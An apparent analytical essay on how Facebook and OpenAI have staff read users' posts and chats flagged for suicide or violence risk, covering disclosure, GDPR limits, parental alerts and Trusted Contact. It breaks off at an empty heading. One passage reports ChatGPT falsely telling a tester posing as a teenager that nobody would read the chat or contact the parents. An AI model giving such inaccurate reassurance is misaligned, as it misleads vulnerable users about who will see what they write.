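Even a good precision figure wouldn't have shown that the classifier or the reviewers could tell who was going to attempt suicide. The classifier was trained on reviewers' past decisions, and Halsband and Heinrichs (2022) point out in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence* that Facebook never published the criteria behind those decisions. If the classifier and the reviewers agreed nine times in ten, that would show only that the classifier was good at imitating the reviewers.

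Mistakes could have serious consequences for users. Halsband and Heinrichs cite a case reported by the New York Times in which a police officer, alerted by Facebook, forced a woman to have a mental health check although she repeatedly said she didn't intend to harm herself. This single case doesn't show how often this happened.

### What users were told

Facebook was far more open about its reviewers than Amazon, Google or Apple were about theirs. Rosen's announcement mentioned them, and the 2018 posts described their work in detail. But Facebook published all of this on its newsroom site and engineering blog, which mostly reach people who go looking. John Torous, a psychiatrist who studies digital mental health, told CNN, in a report that CBS News republished, that the average user "may not even realize this is happening". *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection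 systems* (Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, 2021) also says that users appear to be unaware of the system, but it relies on an earlier paper for this, not a survey of its own.

Users could not opt in or out of the scanning. Emily Cain, a Facebook spokesperson, told Business Insider that "by using Facebook, you are opting into" the scanning of posts, comments and videos. By that definition, using any service means opting into whatever the company does. In practice, someone who objected had to stop posting, much as Siri's users in 2019 had to switch Siri off.

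Users whom reviewers judged to be at risk saw the help-line numbers and suggestions. In its descriptions of that message, Facebook doesn't mention telling users that an employee had read their post, or sending any message to users whose flags a reviewer had dismissed. Facebook told Business Insider that after 30 days it deleted scores too low for review, but didn't answer when asked how long it kept the higher ones.

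### Europe: software without readers

Rosen's announcement excluded the European Union "at present", and The Durango Herald noted at the time that Facebook wouldn't say why. Business Insider and Celedonia and colleagues later described the system as banned there because the GDPR requires specific consent for collecting sensitive data such as mental health information.

In early 2019, Facebook approached the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, with a plan to extend the system there, according to The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* (2021), which draws on the commission's annual report. The commission questioned the plan's legal basis and its safeguards for "special category" data, the GDPR's term for sensitive information such as health data. It suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities first, and Facebook put the plan on hold, so it is too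 strong to say the system was "banned" in the EU. The commission's doubts were about whether Facebook could process the data at all, which is a separate matter from its duty to tell users what it did.

In November 2020 the company introduced part of the system in the EU. Mosseri (2020) explained in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* that software on Facebook and Instagram would make posts less visible if it rated them likely to break the rules on suicide and self-harm, and remove them if it rated this very likely, but would not send them to reviewers. Tara Hopkins, Instagram's policy director for Europe, gave the reason in LBC's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK*. Reviewers sometimes had to decide whether a user needed help, and regulators might consider that a "mental health assessment". Staff could still read posts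 that other users had reported.

Having staff read posts was the main legal difficulty in Europe, though Facebook presented this human review elsewhere as the safeguard against the software's mistakes. The compromise helped other users more than the person in distress, whose post might disappear without anyone contacting them.

In April 2022, after talks with the UK's health department and data protection regulator, Meta began sending British posts to reviewers, who could call emergency services. In an update to Mosseri's post, the company wrote that it still couldn't do this in the EU. Its current help page, *Suicide prevention*, gives the coverage only as "many countries", so a user in Berlin can't learn from it whether staff read flagged posts from there.

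### Was it medical research?

Torous and the biostatistician Ian Barnett brought the complaints together in a medical journal article in early 2019, *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*. They saw an urgent need for new approaches to suicide prevention and praised Facebook's ambition. But they argued that the program was equivalent to medical research, as New Atlas summarised it, and should meet the same standards, including review by outside experts and informed consent.

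US law required neither. David Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford, told CNN that most technology companies fall outside the federal rules on research with human subjects. The health privacy law HIPAA didn't apply to Facebook either, because it covers organisations such as hospitals and insurers.

Facebook denied that it was collecting health data and said its technology did not measure a person's overall suicide risk or anything else about their mental health. The software did score posts rather than people, but that distinction is hard to maintain once a high score can lead to a police visit to the person who wrote the post.

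Davis defended the system mainly on the grounds of speed. She wrote that experts agreed it was crucial to get help to people as fast as possible, and software could find posts that no friend had reported. This is a good argument for automatic detection but a weaker one against telling users about it, because a notice at sign-up would not delay help. Davis also told MPR News that publishing too many details could let people "play games with the system". Yet Facebook's engineers had already published the signals they used, including the kinds of comments that raised a score. The missing information was about results, such as the share of wellness checks that had been justified, and it is hard to see how knowing this would help anyone evade detection.

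Marks, one of the critics, worried that people who feared a visit from the police would stop talking openly about suicide on Facebook. If that is right, a prominent notice would make the problem worse, because it would alert people who didn't know that staff read flagged posts. Neither side had measurements of this effect.

Some outsiders thought the critics were asking too much. Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don’t Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, called it "misguided and alarmist" to regulate the system like medicine. In September 2019 Facebook said it would help researchers look for ways to use social media to prevent suicide (Roache, 2019, *Facebook Will Help Researchers Find Ways to Use Social Media*). This offered some of the openness Barnett and Torous wanted, but it didn't give users a choice.

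Halsband and Heinrichs asked whether Facebook had a duty to look for suicidal users. In their first example, a woman finds a stranger about to jump from a deserted bridge. She has a duty to help because his life is at risk, nobody else is there, and talking to him will probably work and requires little of her. In their second, a maintenance company's cameras sometimes show people climbing over the railing. The company could help only by paying for a rescue service, which most people wouldn't demand of a private firm. They conclude that Facebook has no duty to look for suicidal users and earns no moral credit for its program, though companies may help if they respect users' autonomy and governments set the terms. The camera example is most persuasive about whether to build a detection system, but once an employee has read a credible goodbye message, Facebook's position is much more like the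 woman's.

### From posts to private chats

The system is still running and now depends less on friends' reports. Mosseri said software had detected more than 80 percent of the US accounts that staff referred to local organisations or emergency services between August and October 2020. Meta (2026) counted over 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025, or about 52 a day. This figure isn't directly comparable with the ten a day in 2018, because it also covers Instagram and may include posts that users reported.

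In July 2026 Meta also said it was building a way to contact emergency services when someone's conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggests an imminent risk of suicide. This will apply to adults as well as teenagers. Meta has already begun alerting parents who supervise a teenager's account, and a person reviews every flagged chat before an alert goes out, according to The Next Web (2026).

People who post on Facebook want others to see what they write, so a reviewer is one more reader, though an uninvited one. When someone writes to a chatbot, the reviewer may be the first person to learn what they have written, and they may have chosen the chatbot for that reason. People still care who is paying attention to their posts. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans released an app that alerted Twitter users when someone they followed seemed suicidal, and it met an almost immediate backlash.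 *Social Media Suicide Watch* also distinguishes public posts from posts restricted to followers, where an alert more clearly breaches what the writer agreed to. Chatbot conversations are even more restricted than posts limited to followers.

Chats also lack the comments that helped Facebook's software and reviewers judge how urgent a post was. A chatbot company has to rely on the user's own words, but a chat usually contains many more of them than a post, and the chatbot can ask when the meaning is unclear.

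The case for stepping in is stronger in a chatbot conversation than on Facebook. A friend who sees a worrying post can phone or visit the writer, whatever Facebook does. Nobody else sees the chat, so the company may be the only one able to help.

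## OpenAI's account of its review of ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI described its human review of threatening ChatGPT conversations in a blog post of 26 August 2025, *Helping people when they need it most*. Most of the post is about how ChatGPT answers people in distress, and only three sentences deal with human review. OpenAI wrote that when it detects "users who are planning to harm others", it sends their conversations to "specialized pipelines", where a small team trained on its usage policies reads them and can ban accounts. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may report it to the police. OpenAI was not reporting self-harm cases to the police at the time, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

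Facebook, whose staff called emergency services for users who seemed suicidal, had made the opposite choice. There is a reasonable case for treating threats to others differently from suicide risk. A man who plans to kill his former girlfriend puts her at risk without her knowledge, while a suicidal user is the one in danger, and sending armed officers can make the crisis worse. But this argument about calling the police doesn't settle whether OpenAI's staff should read what suicidal users write, and OpenAI did not make clear whether they did.

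The post's discussion of self-harm covers only software and the chatbot's replies. The phrase "self-harm cases" could mean conversations that a reviewer read and decided not to report, or conversations that only software scored. The New York Times report that OpenAI's investigators at one time didn't search for signs of self-harm makes the second meaning more likely. Someone who told ChatGPT about wanting to die couldn't learn from the post whether an employee might read the conversation.

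The phrase "users who are planning to harm others" is also misleading about whose chats people read. The software picks out text that looks like planning, and most of the people who write such text are harmless. The phrase sounds as if the software has already established a plan, so a law-abiding reader of the post would probably conclude that the review had nothing to do with them.

### Anger about the police

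In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, an article on the technology site Futurism, Al-Sibai complained that the passage was "buried in the middle of a lengthy blog post". The complaint is partly fair. The three sentences come about a third of the way into a post of roughly 1,200 words, under a subheading that includes the words "human review", so anyone who read the post would have seen them. But the title and opening paragraphs give no hint of them, and people who use ChatGPT have little reason to read OpenAI's blog.

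Most of the critics whom Al-Sibai quoted objected to police involvement rather than to the review of conversations. The novelist and musician John Darnielle wrote, sarcastically, that involving the police would surely help. Charles McGuinness, an AI developer, recalled Edward Snowden's disclosures about technology companies' cooperation with US surveillance, and didn't think it paranoid to suspect that "interesting" chats were going to the government. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried that software could flag a lawyer's notes on a client's case, because criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes. These comments come from people who chose to post, so they don't measure what ChatGPT's users in general thought.

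Al-Sibai also asked how OpenAI would know where to send the police. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, the company holds the user's name, contact details and payment information, estimates their general area from their internet address, and has their precise location if they choose to share it. Al-Sibai raised the problem of *swatting* too, in which someone poses as another person and makes threats so that armed police raid that person's home. OpenAI's later posts on review don't address how it would deal with this.

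The article contrasted the announcement with a recent call by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for conversations with ChatGPT to be as private as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because in most American states a therapist may, or must, warn someone whom a patient seriously threatens. But therapists normally explain this limit at the first appointment, before the patient has confided anything, whereas OpenAI explained its limit in a blog post after ChatGPT had been in use for almost three years.

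Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech group, had some sympathy for OpenAI. People had blamed and sued the company over what unwell users did, Cohn wrote, and this was "the entirely predictable course correction". Gizmodo noted a month later that OpenAI had published the post amid news coverage of violent incidents reportedly linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

OpenAI had already disclosed, in vaguer terms, that it could review chats. In 2023 it let users turn off chat history and said it would keep conversations held with history off for 30 days and "review them only when needed to monitor for abuse". SlashGear's *ChatGPT Gives Users More Control Over Their Chat History* warned at the time that staff could still see these chats. By 2025 few people seem to have remembered this, or they minded employees seeing their chats much less than the police seeing them.

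### A fuller description in April 2026

OpenAI described the process in more detail on 28 April 2026, in *Our commitment to community safety*. By then it faced questions about a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had earlier banned the suspect's ChatGPT account without telling the police.

The April post lists OpenAI's detection tools as classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, *hash-matching* and "other monitoring systems", which it does not name. Hash-matching compares a digital fingerprint of a file with the fingerprints of known illegal files. It can find a known abuse image but not a newly typed threat, so OpenAI must rely mostly on classifiers and reasoning models to detect planned violence.

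Human review has two stages. The first reader can dismiss a flagged conversation, give it a lower priority or pass it on. "A limited subset of cases" then gets a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. If OpenAI bans a user, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

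In August 2025 OpenAI mentioned only that reviewers read conversations. In April 2026 it added that they also look at the user's past behaviour, so one flagged chat can lead a reviewer to others that no software flagged. OpenAI doesn't state how far back reviewers may look, or what it means by calling their access "limited". Facebook told a reporter that its initial reviewers didn't see the user's name, but OpenAI doesn't say in either post whether its own reviewers do.

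OpenAI also changed its wording on the police. In August it wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats of serious physical harm to them, and in April that it notifies them of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It also called its criteria flexible, because a user who is planning violence may not state the target, means and timing in a chat. Suppose a user complains for weeks about a former workplace, then asks when the night guard changes shift, but never mentions a weapon or a date. OpenAI could call the police under the flexible criteria, but not under a rule that required all three elements. The flexible criteria should help catch more real attackers, but OpenAI will probably also send the police to more people who were only angry.

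OpenAI dropped the statement that it doesn't report self-harm cases to the police, without replacing it. It did partly answer a question it had left open in August. Before an alert goes to the parents of a teenager with a linked account, "trained human reviewers" as well as software look for signs of acute distress, so staff do read some chats about suicide. The post is much less clear about adults. OpenAI writes that trained staff assess flagged conversations, and doesn't limit this to violence, but it can hardly be literally true of every self-harm flag, given how many there must be.

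It is unclear how much of this was new and how much was existing practice that OpenAI now chose to describe. At least the human review of appeals against account bans was not new, since OpenAI had already described it in a report covering 2024, written to comply with EU law.

### What OpenAI counts

That report is one of two OpenAI has published under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online services to describe their content moderation publicly every year. Both cover only users in the EU. The 2024 report covers ChatGPT, its search tool, two online forums and "GPTs", custom versions of ChatGPT that users build. The 2025 report omits one of the forums and adds Sora 1, a video generator.

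OpenAI explains in its 2024 report that the violations behind an account ban are typically identified through "manual review by human agents", whose work internal experts check regularly. So people were reviewing ChatGPT users' material well before the August 2025 post. The explanation appears in a section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error", but the section gives no error rate for human reviewers, and the report does not give their number.

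The only accuracy figure in that section is for software. OpenAI reports that a new version of its moderation classifier did 42 percent better in an internal test of the "area under precision recall curve", a score between 0 and 1 that summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall. The percentage means little without the starting score, because a rise from 0.30 to 0.43 and one from 0.60 to 0.85 are both improvements of about 42 percent. The score also doesn't measure how often a flagged ChatGPT user turned out to be dangerous.

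OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers readers to separate spreadsheets for all the data and contains no moderator count or error rate. The spreadsheets count the measures OpenAI took on problems it found on its own initiative. A chat that a reviewer read and then dismissed wouldn't appear in that count, because OpenAI took no measure. OpenAI also recorded warnings under the heading for suspensions, so it is hard to tell how many users lost access.

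For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 28 emergency requests, and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation material. The page does not include the number of conversations that safety reviewers read.

The 200-odd police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 are the closest thing to such a figure. They outnumber the content and emergency requests of the previous six months combined, so OpenAI now seems to approach the police more often than governments ask it for what users wrote. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals are rising. The number of referrals also doesn't show how many conversations were read, which could as easily be 2,000 as 200,000.

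In a post on 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised to publish a regular Community Safety Report from early 2027. The post also describes more automatic intervention, which doesn't require anyone to read the conversation. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and will answer more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs of violence.

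The outcome of at least one referral is public. The Florida analyst arrested in May 2026 pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring, according to the South Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He had told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns. If that is true, the reviewers were still right to take him seriously, even though some of what they read was false.

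The case may also be an example of delay. 박 dates the chats to March, and in them the man said he would kill the woman by the end of the month. If that date is right, his deadline passed about two months before the arrest. The sheriff's office had the logs for only about six days, so most of the delay would have been at OpenAI or the FBI.

OpenAI hasn't stated who employs its safety reviewers. Its terms "our team" and "trained personnel" could describe employees or contractors. The US privacy policy lists providers of "support and safety services" among the outside firms that receive personal data, and according to a help article, "trusted service providers" can see users' content when investigating abuse. Some of the reviewers may well work for other companies. The Pulitzer Center investigation of the small group reading disturbing messages begins with Sarah, who used to feel that her job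 was reading people's diaries.

### What users can find in the policies

Whether ChatGPT users can learn about these readers depends on which document they open and in which country. OpenAI's current US privacy policy, dated 10 September 2026, lists nine purposes for which the company uses personal data. The eighth is preventing fraud, illegal activity and misuse, "including by monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms", followed by a link that reads "learn more here". "Content" includes prompts, uploaded files, audio and data from services the user has connected. The policy does not mention human readers.

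OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, dated 24 August 2026, uses the same wording and doesn't mention human readers either. A table gives examples of how OpenAI prevents misuse, such as checking for suspicious sign-ins and using internet addresses to detect abuse, which would make most people think of software. The word "monitoring" doesn't rule out review by people, but neither did "training" in what Amazon told Alexa's owners.

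OpenAI bases much of its monitoring on its "legitimate interests", and European users can object to processing on that ground, a right the American policy lacks. But the GDPR lets a company override an objection if it has compelling reasons, and preventing a murder would surely count as one, so objecting is unlikely to work as an opt-out from safety review.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* say that the company uses "automated systems and human review" to find and deal with content that breaks its rules. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, first captured this clause on 11 May 2026 (*Automated and Human Content Moderation Applied*, 2026), though the clause may be older. The service found clauses of this type on 139 of the 343 platforms it follows.

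OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, contain no such clause. They mention "human review" only when advising users to check ChatGPT's answers, "including using human review as appropriate". OpenAI's *Service terms* of 13 November 2026, which are part of the same contract, do not mention people reading chats either. The difference is probably due to the Digital Services Act, which requires a service's terms to cover content moderation, including human review. OpenAI has already written the sentence for Europeans and could easily add it to the *Terms of Use*.

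An American who follows the "learn more here" link probably reaches the page on transparency and content moderation, where OpenAI writes that it monitors activity with "a combination of automated technologies and human review". OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, the version of 29 July 2026, still says that staff "may review flagged content". The main change since the 4 May version is that users now appeal through a form instead of by email. On the Italian site, only the title and a few labels are in Italian, so the text about human review is in English.

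The most direct statement is in a help article, *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services*, which OpenAI updated in early December 2026. Under the heading "Authorized human access to content", it gives four reasons why staff and outside providers may look at what users write:

- investigating abuse or a security incident
- helping a user who has asked for support, or fixing a fault
- handling legal matters
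- improving the models, unless the user has opted out

OpenAI also states that it logs all such access. None of the four reasons clearly covers a reviewer who reads a teenager's chats for signs of acute distress, although OpenAI describes this practice in its April post. A suicidal user is not committing abuse and hasn't necessarily asked the company for help.

The heading is the tenth of twelve in the article, below instructions for reusing a phone number. The text under it ends with a warning: "Please do not enter sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used." The advice is clear, but it doesn't fit how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that people bring it "deeply personal decisions", and someone who followed the warning strictly couldn't ask about a divorce or a diagnosis.

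OpenAI's help centre also has a more reassuring article, *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Its introduction refers to "automated and human systems", but the section on ChatGPT mentions a trained team only for reviewing what other people report. According to the article, software finds problematic prompts and warns the user or blocks the reply. A user who read only this article would reasonably think that nobody at OpenAI looks at a chat unless another person has reported it.

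The table shows how many pages a user must open to reach each statement, assuming that ChatGPT links directly to the terms, the privacy policy and the help centre, and that "learn more here" leads to the transparency page. The real number of clicks is probably higher.

| Document | Wording about human readers | Pages to open from the chat |
|---|---|---|
| US privacy policy | None ("monitoring any Content") | – |
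| Europe privacy policy | None (same phrase) | – |
| Terms of Use outside Europe | None | – |
| Europe Terms of Use | "automated systems and human review" | 1: the terms |
| Transparency page | "Our team may review flagged content" | 2: the privacy policy (or Europe's terms), then this page |
| Help article | "Authorized human access to content" | 2: the help centre, then the article |

Someone who already suspects that people read chats only has to check two pages to confirm it. The bigger problem is that users have no reason to look. Someone outside Europe could read the whole contract and privacy policy, which is far more than most people do, and still not know that people read chats.

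### Temporary chats and the training opt-out

Privacy-minded users are likely to try two settings, and neither prevents safety review. One is temporary chat, which isn't saved in the user's history or used to train models. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* states that the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days "for safety purposes". The article doesn't mention human readers, but it doesn't exempt temporary chats from safety review either, and a safety copy would be of little use if neither software nor staff could examine it. OpenAI's privacy policies also allow it to keep temporary chats for longer than 30 days for safety or legal reasons.

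*If I disable history, what happens when the conversation closes?*, an OpenAI help article still online in July 2026, repeats the company's 2023 promise to "review" chats with history disabled only to monitor for abuse. The current article mentions only that OpenAI keeps a copy. The older wording is slightly plainer, because a user who reads "review" might wonder who does the reviewing.

The other setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts. Users can switch it off under Settings > Data controls. In the help article on data access, the words "unless you have opted out" apply only to improving the models, not to investigating abuse.

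If a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. If a user turns off memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier chats, ChatGPT's safety features can still use some context from those chats in rare, high-risk situations.

A reviewer could still read a conversation that the user has deleted and believes is gone. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it needs them for security or legal reasons, and it may keep content that led to a ban.

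## Alerts to parents and trusted contacts: review announced in the conversation

OpenAI tells users the most about human review in two optional features for people who may be thinking about suicide. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's and get an alert if the teenager seems to be in danger. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name a *trusted contact*, such as a brother or close friend, who gets a similar alert. In both features, staff read the conversation before OpenAI sends an alert about suicide, but only the adult feature includes an in-chat notice.

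### What parents receive and what teenagers are told

Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation to link their accounts, and the other has to accept it. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that software looks for signs that a linked teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and "a small team of specially trained people" reviews the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push alert, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI expected some false alarms but thought it better to alert parents than to stay silent.

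The alert gives parents little detail. A WIRED reporter saw a demonstration email whose subject line mentioned safety concerns but not suicide, according to the article reposted in Awesome Capital's *For 2nd time in a month, OpenAI rolls out parental controls* (2025). Parents could ask for the times of the messages but would not be given quotes from them. If reviewers thought a teenager was in danger and OpenAI couldn't reach the parents, it might contact the police.

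A stranger reads the teenager's words, but the parent doesn't see them even after a safety notification. Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls* suggested otherwise when it told parents that they wouldn't see a child's chat history "unless your child says something that triggers a safety notification". OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help article from late November 2026, states that the company's support staff can't give parents a transcript.

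OpenAI has added triggers since the launch. On 13 July 2026 it began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager for violent activity, according to an update on the Swedish page of the launch post, OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025). It added eating disorders as a trigger in August, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). By late November it was also introducing alerts when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over a serious concern about violence.

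According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers still assess concerns about self-harm and eating disorders before an alert goes out. Alerts about violence "may follow a different review process", which OpenAI doesn't describe. In a version of the article from the summer, the same small team handled both self-harm and violence. A parent who now receives an alert about violence can't be sure that a person read the chat first.

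OpenAI tells teenagers less than it tells their parents. In the summer version, it told them that linking lets a parent manage certain settings and "receive safety notifications in limited situations", without giving the parent access to their conversations. That is accurate about the parent, but it leaves out the reviewers, who are mentioned only further down, in a section addressed to parents. A teenager who read the passage would reasonably conclude that nobody reads the chats. OpenAI's articles on the feature also don't mention any message telling the teenager that a reviewer has read a chat or that an alert has gone out, so most teenagers will presumably find out from a parent.

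Linking accounts also takes away a teenager's control over quality grading, because only the parent can then change the setting that allows OpenAI to use the teenager's chats to improve its models. OpenAI listed this setting as off by default in the summer version and on by default in November.

### Late alerts, missing alerts and a false reassurance

OpenAI had led parents to expect alerts within hours. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates technology for children, tested the feature a few weeks after launch and found that alerts often took more than 24 hours to arrive. The organisation had advised OpenAI on the controls, so it had no obvious reason to make them look bad.

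Nelson (2026), in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, reported a worse result. Posing as a 13-year-old for several weeks, Nelson sent messages such as "I want to end my life" and received no alerts. This is weaker evidence, because Nelson was writing for BrightCanary, which sells a rival monitoring app, and didn't report how many messages the test included. An outsider also can't tell whether the software missed the messages or a reviewer read and dismissed them, perhaps after recognising a test.

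Nelson, posing as the teenager, also asked ChatGPT whether it would tell the parents. One answer was "No one is going to read this and contact your parents." This contradicts OpenAI's description of the feature, although it may have happened to be true in Nelson's test. A help article does little for a teenager who asks about this in the chat and gets a false answer.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

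When parental alerts began, the WIRED reporter thought it "highly unlikely" that OpenAI would extend them to adults, because of its privacy concerns. OpenAI announced an adult version about seven months later in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), and dealt with the privacy problem by letting adults choose whether to have a contact, and whom.

Suppose a woman who has had depression before decides, while she is well, to add her brother as a trusted contact. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, she enters his name and email address in the settings, adds his phone number if she wishes, and ticks a consent box. He receives an invitation that explains the role, and the feature stays off unless he accepts within a week. Either of them can end the arrangement later. She can have only one contact, who must be an adult. She couldn't set up the feature in an employer's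 or university's ChatGPT workspace.

Some months later she tells ChatGPT at two in the morning that she has found a home for her cat and written the letters. Software flags the conversation. ChatGPT then tells her that OpenAI may notify her brother, encourages her to contact him herself, and suggests how to begin. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour.

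If the reviewers see a serious safety concern, her brother gets a short message by email, text or app. He learns that suicide came up in a potentially worrying way and that he should check in with her, but he doesn't see any of the chat. If the reviewers dismiss the flag, he hears nothing. OpenAI doesn't mention telling her the outcome in either case.

OpenAI leaves the decision about what to do to her brother, who knows her far better than any reviewer but has less information because he hasn't seen the letters. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises him to ask her plainly about suicide, and to call the emergency services if she may be in immediate danger. OpenAI is probably still right to withhold the chat, because many people would never name a contact who might receive a transcript.

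### Whether the wording mentions a reader

OpenAI promises in its main help article on the feature, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, that if the user doesn't see the in-chat notice, "the conversation will not be sent for human review".

The promise probably doesn't cover every kind of review, though. If the woman had written about killing her ex-husband, staff could have read the chat under OpenAI's separate process for threats to others, and OpenAI doesn't describe any such notice for that process.

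OpenAI's announcement and help article both describe the in-chat notice but don't quote it. According to both, the notice tells the user that the contact may get a message. Neither mentions that the notice tells the user a person will read the conversation. Someone who has read the help article can work that out, but someone who hasn't would probably assume that software alone decides whether to text the brother. OpenAI could fix this by adding a sentence such as "A trained reviewer will read this conversation first."

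The table compares the wording that different people see. The settings screen comes from OpenAI's leaflet *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).

| Where | Who sees it | Wording | Mentions a human reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings screen for parental alerts, October 2025 | Parent | "If we detect certain serious safety concerns, we will notify you" | No |
| Help passage on linking a parent, summer 2026 | Teenager | A parent can "receive safety notifications in limited situations" | No |
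| Help article on adding a contact | Adult user | "Select the consent checkbox" | No |
| Main help article on Trusted Contact | Adult user | "trained human reviewers may review the conversation" | Yes |
| In-chat notice, as OpenAI describes it | Adult user | OpenAI may notify the contact | Not in the description |
| Sample alert | Trusted contact | "We recently detected a conversation" | No |

The app also shows an information page during set-up. If that page doesn't mention the reviewers, a user can tick the consent box without knowing that strangers may read the chat. The sample alert is misleading in a smaller way, because it warns the contact that "our systems" may misinterpret a conversation, although a person has approved every alert.

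### An adult who has not enrolled

Suppose a man types the same words but has never opened the Trusted Contact settings. ChatGPT should point him to a helpline, but OpenAI doesn't describe any notice that would tell him about human review. It also hasn't made clear whether staff read adults' conversations about suicide outside this feature.

OpenAI wrote the help article for people who use the feature. He therefore can't draw a conclusion from the absence of a notice, as the woman can, even though the article's promise, taken literally, would cover him too. There is some reason to think that nobody reads his chat, because OpenAI has no contact to alert and, at least in 2025, didn't report self-harm to the police.

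One reason OpenAI offers human review to people who enrol may be that it takes few reviewers. Suppose a million adults have a trusted contact and are as likely as other users to write about suicidal planning. At the error rates in the earlier suicide example, the classifier would flag about 2,350 of them a week. With the same reading time as in that example, this would take five full-time reviewers, compared with about 4,400 for all of ChatGPT's users.

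In this example, about 1,000 of the 2,350 people flagged each week don't belong in the category. Reviewers can prevent false alerts to their contacts, but the users have already seen the notice by then. A novelist working on a suicide scene, for example, would be told that OpenAI might text her mother.

### Consent in calm, notice in crisis

Someone who is well can think carefully about whom to name and talk to that person first. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, similarly said in the announcement that choosing a trusted person in advance can make it easier to seek support. Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, also welcomed the feature. Neither is independent of OpenAI, which worked with the association on the feature and has De Choudhury on its expert council. Both endorsed human connection in general and didn't address the reviewers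 or the in-chat notice.

The woman's consent may be out of date by the time of the crisis. She may have fallen out with her brother, or he may be the cause of the crisis. The notice gives her a last chance to object, but OpenAI doesn't explain how. She can remove him in the settings at any time, but OpenAI doesn't say whether this would stop an alert that reviewers are already considering.

The notice could also lead her to close the app, continue without logging in, or choose vaguer words next time. Common Sense Media argues that chatbots should quickly hand people over to human care in conversations about mental health. By that standard, an abandoned chat is a success if she then calls her brother, but a serious failure if she stops talking to anyone. OpenAI has published no figures on how often either happens, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of warning.

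Even so, giving the notice seems better than staying silent. The risk of tipping off an attacker doesn't arise when the person in danger is the user. Without a notice, she would learn from her brother's call that OpenAI had acted on what she wrote. Nelson likewise argues that teenagers are more likely to evade the safeguards in future if ChatGPT leads them to believe that nobody will tell their parents and somebody then does. That is a good reason to give linked teenagers the notice that adults get, though some might hide their distress if they knew a parent was about to be told.

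Critics have mostly attacked the parental feature for how little it covers. Teenagers can open a second account, use ChatGPT without logging in, or unlink their account from their parent's, although unlinking triggers a message to the parent. Emily Cherkin, a Seattle parent who campaigns for more careful use of technology in schools, told Consumer Reports that such controls put the burden on parents rather than the company. Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took, and how often the system failed to send one. OpenAI's articles on Trusted Contact contain no figures on enrolment or false alerts.

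### Similar alerts at other companies

Meta first offered parents alerts about chats with Meta AI in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and planned to offer them worldwide by the end of 2026, according to Good Morning America. Instagram had already announced alerts for parents whose children repeatedly search for terms associated with suicide, as PBS's *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens repeatedly search* (2026) reported. Google responds to a possible crisis in Gemini by directing the user to a hotline, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*.

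Meta may not always have a person check every flagged chat. The company promised manual review "as we continue to improve our detection", in a statement quoted in Manx Radio's *Meta to alert parents if teenagers ask Instagram AI chatbot about suicide*. If Meta later decides its software is accurate enough to work alone, fewer strangers will read teenagers' chats, but nobody will catch mistaken alerts before they reach a parent.

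## The Tumbler Ridge account: a violence flag, a human review and a ban

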